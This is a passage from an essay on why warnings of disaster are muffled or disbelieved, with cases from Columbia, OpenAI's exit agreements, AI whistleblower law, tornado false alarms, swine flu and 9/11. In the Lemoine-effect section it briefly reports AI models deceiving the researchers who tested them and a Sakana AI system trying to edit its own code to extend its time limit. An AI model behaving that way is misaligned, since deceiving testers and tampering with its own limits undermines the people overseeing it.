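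The concerns that engineers did voice became weaker as they passed up to managers. When the team presented its findings on 24 January, so many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team found no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had taken the briefing, summarized it for Ham's team without showing the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion turned to repairs after landing, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. Engineers also filtered their own findings. Bob Daugherty, at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated landings with two flat tyres and sent his favourable results to a wide group, but his worst ones only to his managers and selected engineers.

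Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports that Ham said afterwards she had never received a formal request for images, and transcripts confirm that her team's meetings did not discuss one. She also had the engineers' own conclusion that the flight was safe. When a manager called in engineers on 27 January, they all agreed with that conclusion, though they still wanted the images. Her defence is therefore stronger than the popular story suggests, but it doesn't explain why she asked who had a requirement for images and never asked the people doing the analysis what they needed.

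Part of the explanation may be that if foam was dangerous, the next shuttle flight would have to wait. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Ham, who was to help manage the next flight, wrote to her superior that the earlier case for flying despite foam loss "was lousy then and still is", but her questions were mostly about that launch. She also believed that nothing could be done for Columbia. The board concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had known about the damage early enough.

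### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used a contract to keep former employees quiet, while NASA kept its engineers quiet without one. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

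In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let employees go public if that failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers said ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

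Ending the agreements did not remove the fear of losing one's job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections; she denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff still see it as a warning. The case closely resembles Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion. Colleagues may become more cautious even if the company is telling the truth.

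### The law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It bars them from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected even if the danger involves nothing illegal, which fills the gap the letter's signers had described. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported at least monthly, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. If these rules work as intended, a manager can no longer stop a concern by failing to pass it on.

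The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to public posts or press interviews.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can use it to make reports and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers would cover such reports. The ban should help employees in Europe, but a researcher in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use against an American employer.

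The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans for AI as unsettled.

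Federal action could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a package of House bills that would, according to a sponsor's office, replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The final wording would determine whether the protections in California's SB 53 survived.

### What a resignation can bring about

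Jacob Coxon took his warning straight to the public, a step that neither American law would clearly protect. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Another Anthropic researcher had left earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in peril.

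Coxon's warning did reach people. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and within days he published a plan that would give outside evaluators a place inside the company.

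But under that plan Anthropic would keep building. By November, the resignation had brought neither a binding slowdown nor a federal law. Coxon's influence on Amodei's response is also hard to judge, since Amodei had already signed an employees' statement on pacing development in July. Coxon himself gave more credit to events. In posts translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he said that incidents such as AI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible.

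### Is silence a smaller danger in AI?

General warnings are probably easier to voice at AI companies than in other industries. Rocha would not send an email to his own managers, whereas Hubinger said publicly, under his own name and while working for Anthropic, that his employer had no plan. Few engineers in aviation, medicine or finance could say anything comparable about their firms. Researchers who are in demand elsewhere risk less by speaking, and an employee who talks about extinction breaks no unspoken rule if the company's leaders do so too.

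Someone can say that AI could kill everyone without embarrassing anybody in particular. But someone who says that last week's test results don't justify this month's release is criticizing a decision and the manager who made it, and may need confidential data to make the case. Confidentiality agreements and the usual rules against speaking up apply fully to such specific warnings, yet these are the warnings a regulator could act on. Coxon's posts gave outsiders a serious judgment from someone who had worked at both companies, but little they could check.

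Even the general warnings may be weakened before they reach the public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. His claim is hard to verify, but Hubinger's reply lends it some support.

Outsiders also hear only from employees who speak up. They don't know how many others have dropped a concern, or how many concerns managers have played down. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received under SB 53. A low number of reports could mean that little is wrong or that few people dare to report problems.

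## Why people who warn are not believed

Someone who receives a warning usually can't check the danger directly, and has to infer how likely it is from the warner's record, what the warner stands to gain, how the warner speaks, and how often such warnings are false alarms. A warning is a false alarm if the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted. Prejudice and laziness explain some disbelief, but a careful listener can also come to disbelieve a warning by sound reasoning, because most warnings of rare events are wrong even when competent people give them.

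### A good inspector whose warnings are mostly wrong

Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 dams, five of which will fail within ten years unless someone repairs them. She gives a warning about 80% of the dams that will fail and only 5% of the sound ones. That comes to four of the five dangerous dams and about 50 of the 995 sound ones, so about four of her 54 warnings are correct. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

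P(failure | warning) = (0.8 × 0.005) / (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 7.4%.

She is right about 95% of the dams, but about 13 of every 14 warnings she gives are wrong. Nearly all the dams are sound, so even a small error rate among them produces most of her warnings.

A dam owner who gets a warning from her should therefore think his dam is probably safe, but he shouldn't ignore her. The chance of failure has risen from 0.5% to 7.4%, so repairs are worth making if they cost less than 7.4% of the loss they would avoid. He can also pay for a second inspection, which is cheaper than repairs. If another inspector has the same error rates, makes mistakes independently of the first and also gives a warning, the chance rises to about 56%.

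An inspector's record is less help to the person she warns than he might expect. If her last five warnings were all wrong, he may conclude that she is bad at her job, but five warnings from an inspector as good as she is would all be wrong about two times in three.

Motive matters more. Suppose her firm also sells repairs, and this leads her to warn about 20% of sound dams instead of 5%. The chance that any one warning is correct then falls to about 2%. This can happen without her lying, if she decides every doubtful case in the firm's favor. If the owner wrongly suspects her of this bias, he will discount an honest warning just as heavily.

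When someone who warns about a dam sounds frightened, her fear is evidence only if she sounds that way just about dams that look very bad. An owner who meets her once can't tell whether she always sounds frightened.

American tornado forecasters are in much the same position as the inspector. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), they warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, but about three in four of their warnings are false. They could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would miss more tornadoes. Since 2012 forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and both the share of warnings that are false and the share of tornadoes they warn of have fallen.

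### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy wanted a way to recognize correct warnings before the disaster. In their book *Warnings* (2017), they studied experts whose correct warnings had been ignored, and called them Cassandras after the prophetess of Greek myth. Clarke argues in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that these experts and the issues they raise share attributes that "should allow us to distinguish in advance" between a likely prophet and a scaremonger. He and Eddy turned the attributes into a four-part scheme, the Cassandra Coefficient.

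| Part | Some of what Clarke and Eddy look for |
|---|---|
| The warning | The event has no precedent, sounds outlandish or is too large to take in |
| The decision-makers | Nobody has clear responsibility, other business fills the agenda, or the remedy offends their ideology |
| The warner | A proven technical expert who works from data and feels personally responsible, but may be anxious or off-putting |
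| The critics | They have a professional stake in the dispute, lack expertise, or say that now is not the time |

Much of this explains why people ignore a warning but doesn't show whether the warning is true. For example, an imaginary catastrophe also has no precedent and sounds outlandish.

Another problem is that everyone in the chosen cases was right, including a diplomat who foresaw the rise of the Islamic State, an accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, and a scientist who said that New Orleans's levees would not withstand a major hurricane. The cases therefore can't show how common the same traits are among people who were wrong. If 80% of Cassandras are experts who work from data, but so are 80% of mistaken warners, that trait doesn't help to tell them apart.

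An off-putting personality could appear on a list of traits shared by people whose correct warnings were ignored, even if it had nothing to do with being right. Likeable experts with correct warnings are more likely to persuade people to prevent the disaster, and a collection of ignored warnings leaves out those who succeed.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* applies the scheme to several warnings. It scores the Madoff case high for the warner, moderate for the decision-makers, and low for the warning and the critics. The reviewer concludes that the scheme would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff fairly low priority, although the case was one of the book's examples. He also considered al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and dihydrogen monoxide, a chemical name for water used to parody health scares, and answered "maybe" to both. He expects that Clarke and Eddy would score the Madoff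 case differently, and if so, the result depends heavily on who does the scoring.

The 2011 tsunami in Japan is a better comparison because some people who warned about it succeeded. Many had warned that Japan's precautions overlooked evidence from a tsunami in the year 869, and the operators of one nuclear site listened and built adequate protection. The only difference the reviewer could find was that the person who succeeded seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. Confidence may help people be believed, including those who are mistaken.

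Clarke's advice to favour experts who ask others to prove them wrong is more useful, since it gives the listener something like the dam owner's second inspection. But MIT News quotes him as saying that Cassandras typically report that no other expert could disprove their data. Experts' failure to disprove a warning supports it less when the harm is far in the future and nobody yet has data that could disprove it.

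The book also covers artificial intelligence, through the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bayesian Investor thinks it describes his concerns fairly well but seriously misstates how many experts agreed with him. According to the book, nearly every expert in the field believed that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving itself, would happen within seventy years, and most expected it by 2040. The reviewer says that fewer than half expected such an explosion at all, and suggests that Clarke and Eddy confused it with AI reaching human level. Their overstatement made the warning look stronger, and few readers outside the field would have noticed the error.

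Clarke proposes a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no other part of government is addressing. The reviewer thinks the office would be cheap enough to try, though he doubts it would make much difference. If it recorded every warning it received, including the mistaken ones, it could also provide the evidence needed to test the scheme fairly.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

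In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop listening after several false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this in a laboratory. Participants used overnight temperature forecasts to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, and some also had advice from a computerized aid. For one group, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), about the normal rate. For another, 38 of 56 were false alarms (68%). Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the second group trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it. The effect was moderate. Because that group also received eleven more recommendations, people may have reacted more to the number of false alarms than to their share. Reducing false alarms below the normal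 rate did not significantly improve compliance, according to Lim and colleagues.

Field studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. A county's false alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People are unlikely to lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed, so counties with many false alarms may differ from others in some other way that also affects behaviour.

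People have trouble counting false alarms. The National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false. Some interviewees counted a tornado that changed direction as a false alarm, and others thought the term meant a siren that went off by accident.

Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and matched their answers to county records. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of tornado warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to act, perhaps because people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to every alarm. But on average 87% or 88% of the warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The study therefore can't show how people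 would behave where most warnings came true.

The economists Simmons and Sutter, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the tornadoes' frequency and strength and the length of the warning. Trainor and colleagues point out that this evidence is only indirect, since nobody measured what the victims did when the warning came.

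Trust may also decline without disappearing. In Carnation, Washington, where a siren repeatedly went off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic but would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Another drove to the evacuation site every time. Checking first is reasonable when there is time, as with the dam, but can be fatal when the danger is minutes away.

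The cry-wolf effect is probably real but smaller than forecasters fear. One reason may be that sheltering from a tornado takes only a few minutes, so people can obey warnings that are usually wrong without losing much. They might be less patient with warnings that require a large sacrifice.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new influenza virus that resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that experts took so small an outbreak so seriously because it fitted several expected patterns. New strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. One theory, based on only three US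 epidemics (1946, 1957 and 1968), held that epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977. Another held that dangerous strains came back every sixty or seventy years.

In March most members of the government's advisory committee on immunization favoured vaccinating the whole population. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this, but by some accounts David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and a few others considered the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought distribution would take too long. Their worry had some basis, since in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. President Gerald Ford then met leading scientists, who unanimously supported vaccination, though many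 felt he had already decided.

Two studies, one on monkeys and one on people, soon suggested that the virus was mild. In the human study, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms while two had none. The vaccination programme went ahead, but the CDC suspended it over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, when about 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

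The warning was wrong, but acting on it may still have been sensible. Governments spent about $125 million on the programme, and the lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million. The pandemic of 1957 had cost the country $7 billion and that of 1968 $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, it was worth its cost at any probability above about 3% for a repeat of 1957, or 6% for a repeat of 1968. If it could have prevented only half, the thresholds double. These figures leave out the deaths and illness that the vaccine caused, but also the chance of a pandemic as severe as that of 1918.

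Hansen and Tickner conclude that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously a mistake. This is fair for the decision to make the vaccine, but the case for injecting people at once was weaker. The committee never properly compared this with storing the vaccine, and the evidence that the virus was mild came before most of the injections.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that unfounded scares have led governments to restrict many harmless things. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published Hansen and Tickner's review of such claims, which includes their account of swine flu. They searched the literature for alleged false alarms in health and environmental policy and found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had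 acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose it.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
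| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were swine flu, saccharin, a maize disease, and food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to allow. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the maize disease to destroy much of the crop again, but that didn't happen.

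An earlier version of the analysis appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Replying in *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) accused them of labelling highly uncertain risks as real. He said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that such criteria could have led them to miss false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but thought the main result would still hold.

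The acid rain case partly supports Cox's criticism. A 1996 US government assessment found that most forest ecosystems were not known to have been harmed, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests. Hansen and Tickner therefore counted the risk as real. By this standard, a warning is correct if any harm occurs, even if it is much less than predicted.

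The standard for calling an alarm false is much harder to meet, because it is difficult to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A mistaken alarm about cancer could therefore remain undecided for decades. Hansen and Tickner classed 32 cases as either real risks or false positives. Four of these, or one in eight, were false positives, compared with one in 22 of the whole list.

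The review also does not show how often people who warn are wrong. It put the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism in the unregulated group because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The claim was therefore not a regulatory false positive, but it was certainly a false warning, and anyone deciding how far to trust people who warn should count it. Hansen and Tickner also argue that regulators try harder to avoid needless action than to avoid missing real dangers. If so, few regulatory actions are likely to be mistaken, but more might be if regulators began to act on weaker evidence.

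The review shows that critics who complain about false alarms are often unreliable themselves, since their lists of false alarms included asbestos in schools, ozone depletion, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer.

### Who warns about AI, and why

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. This is unusual, since industries more often deny that their products are dangerous. Hansen and Tickner report that some industries have recruited scientists to cast doubt on a hazard, whether or not it was real. A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interest. Critics reply that the warning advertises the product, because anything that could threaten humanity must be very powerful, and that it may lead to regulation that a large company can afford but its smaller rivals can't.

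To judge this charge, we have to ask how likely the company would be to give the same warning if it thought the danger was small. If it would give the warning anyway, the warning is no evidence of danger, just as an inspector who warned about every dam would tell the owners nothing. The danger could still be real, but people would have to judge it on other evidence.

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing fits some cases better than others. Marketing doesn't easily explain why Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, or why Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Dario Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic is harder to interpret, because an executive might make it sincerely or mainly to make the company look responsible.

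Someone who gives up a fortune to warn others almost certainly believes the warning but may still be wrong, since people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. People who work on AI safety may have chosen the field because they were already worried about AI. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than the same agreement among people who started with no opinion.

Experts also disagree widely about the size of the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, while other researchers consider this very unlikely. Listeners may ignore the whole subject because of this disagreement, though it doesn't justify doing so. If a listener thinks an expert who says 10% and one who says 0.1% are equally likely to be right, the average estimate is about 5%. Even if the listener thinks the sceptic is nine times as likely to be right, the average is still about 1%.

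However, alarmists could exploit this reasoning. If a listener gives some weight to every forecaster, people can gain influence simply by naming a high number. The listener therefore has to judge how much weight each forecaster deserves, and track records are little help because nobody has one for predicting human extinction. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year are easier to check, and some have proved too low, but a person who correctly predicts the systems' capabilities can still be wrong about whether they will kill anyone.

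### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names a general problem after him. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because current systems are too weak to justify it. By the time later systems do justify it, people have learned to treat the concern as foolish, so nobody can easily raise it again.

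Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a research system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. None of these systems was capable of serious harm, but people used to say that such behaviour would count as a warning sign, and the world did little when it appeared.

Part of the claim is true almost by definition, since the first person to raise any alarm will usually be someone who is easily alarmed. The evidence is mixed for the more important part, that an early alarm makes later ones less credible. The weather research suggests that repeated false alarms reduce trust somewhat, but people in those studies learned within hours whether the danger had come, whereas a warning about AI may remain unsettled for years. Coxon's posts had far more views than Jan Leike's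 similar complaint two years earlier. Views don't measure belief, but this counts against a strong version of the effect, since the earlier warning clearly did not stop people from paying attention to the later one.

The effect may be stronger for Lemoine's subject, machine consciousness, because developers have changed what their models say about it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes OpenAI's guidelines of April 2025, which told ChatGPT not to make confident claims about its own consciousness "or lack thereof". The instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 likewise told it to treat the question as open. These answers are defensible, given how little anyone knows. But a model's claim to be conscious is weak evidence if it learned to talk from human writing, and its silence is no evidence against consciousness if its developer told it not to make that claim. People who expected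 to learn about machine consciousness from what machines said would now need other evidence, such as what happens inside the models.

People who warn about AI can avoid some of the damage from false alarms by saying which systems they mean. If a researcher says that today's model is harmless but that one able to copy itself to other computers would not be, the warning doesn't become a false alarm when today's model causes no harm.

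## Why threats without precedent are discounted

People may discount a warning, even from someone they trust, if nothing like the predicted harm has ever happened. Officials can fail in three ways: nobody thinks of the event; someone thinks of it, but no agency plans for it or watches for signs of it; or an agency has a plan but doesn't take it seriously because the danger seems unreal. More imagination helps in the first case, but does little for a government whose own experts described the event years earlier.

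### Aircraft as weapons before 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report, puts imagination first among four kinds of failure. But it also shows that several people had imagined such an attack.

In 1995 a terrorist in custody told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998 American intelligence received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. That year Richard Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up aircraft to intercept it, but would need rules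 of engagement from the president and had no way to get them. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

In 1999, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios. Its analysts thought this unlikely because al-Qaeda would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide attack would leave no opportunity to do so. At NORAD, the command that guards North American airspace, someone suggested an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

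The main failure was therefore that no plan included the idea. Some experts did fail to think of it. A presidential commission on aviation security, set up in 1996, consulted widely but never mentioned suicide hijackings. The threat also felt unreal, even to people who knew about it. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they had understood Osama bin Laden was dangerous, but the Commission judged that the threat "had not yet become compelling". Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. A week beforehand, Clarke urged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike, and even he wrote of hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

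The Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It meant a method that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs, and propose defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for attacks using aircraft. If it had, the Commission believes, analysts would soon have seen that al-Qaeda needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and would have known to watch flight schools. In August 2001 CIA leaders received a briefing on the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student, under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warning system, because nobody had decided beforehand that flight training mattered.

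Unlike officials at the time, the Commission knew which scenario to look for. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threats. No agency could have worked through all of them. However, some of the defences the Commission lists, such as stronger cockpit doors and longer no-fly lists, would also have helped against ordinary hijackings, so officials could have justified them without believing a suicide attack was likely.

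### The odds of something that has never happened

The cost-loss threshold is hard to apply to an event without precedent, because the record gives no frequency to compare with it. The observed frequency is zero, but an estimate of zero would make every precaution a waste of money. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a way round this called the rule of succession. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p every year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A quiet year is likelier if p is small, so after n quiet years we weight each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced such a record. The estimate for the next year is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

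∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

A lack of precedent lowers the estimate but never to zero. After 50 years without the event, the estimate is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%, which would still justify a cheap precaution against a large loss.

The rule is nearly useless when the record is short. With no record, it gives a 50% chance of the event in the next year, but also a 50% chance in the next month if we count in months. It also misleads when the hazard is growing, because it assumes the chance stays the same. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year.

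| Year | True chance of disaster that year | Estimate from the rule, if every earlier year was quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 11% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 9% |

Someone who followed the rule would be far too worried at the start and far too calm by year ten. They couldn't tell from the quiet years that they were wrong, since the chance of getting through the first nine without a disaster is about 57%.

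To judge a threat without precedent, it is better to ask what the event would require and which of those things already exist. By 2001 terrorists had hijacked airliners and had carried out suicide attacks with trucks and a boat. They still lacked a trained pilot willing to die. Officials would have learned more by asking how soon al-Qaeda could find one than by counting the years without such an attack.

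Most people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, rather than by calculating. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. An event with no examples can therefore seem almost impossible. Sometimes fiction supplies an example. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his concern about aircraft owed more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. His concern turned out to be justified, but a novel about something impossible would have been just as easy to remember.

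Clarke later called the habit of rejecting a prediction because the event would be the first of its kind "initial occurrence syndrome." It is one of the traits in the scheme he and R. P. Eddy devised to recognize correct warnings. His example on Big Think is Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, who predicted that terrorists would seize a territory containing cities of more than a million people. Clarke believes officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating because no terrorist group had ever done this. But they also had other reasons for doubt, since experts in Israel, Jordan, Britain and Germany did not see the danger either, and Ford wanted the United States to give substantial training and equipment to one side in Syria.

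The nuclear accident at Fukushima, another of Clarke's cases, had a precedent in the tsunami of 869, but that was far beyond living memory. In 1976, by contrast, a swine flu outbreak at one army base was enough to start a national vaccination programme, largely because the virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic. A small sign can prompt a large response if people already know what disaster it might lead to.

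People may know that something is possible without it feeling real to them. War on the Rocks cites the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can build and what they can imagine it doing. An official may accept that a weapon could kill millions, yet be unable to picture this vividly enough to change their plans for the week. Anders's idea is not a tested finding, but it fits what the Commission found about the two presidents.

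### The fire alarm that will not ring

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close will not get one. AGI means AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People don't want to look panicky, so they act calm while watching the others, who are also acting calm.

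A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people can always explain the signs away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. Critics can respond to any new achievement by saying that the task was easier for machines than people had thought.

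Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to settle whether AGI is near. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Leading AI researchers have said they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence really impresses them. Yudkowsky replies that these signs will appear only just before AGI arrives, if they appear beforehand at all.

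As a test, he suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then act without hesitation, other people's opinions are holding them back rather than uncertainty about AI.

Wright and Fermi are weak evidence because Yudkowsky chose them for having been wrong. He admits that plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right. One reader objected that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Researchers could likewise agree in advance on a sign and how to respond to it, although Yudkowsky doubts that any two proposed signs would match.

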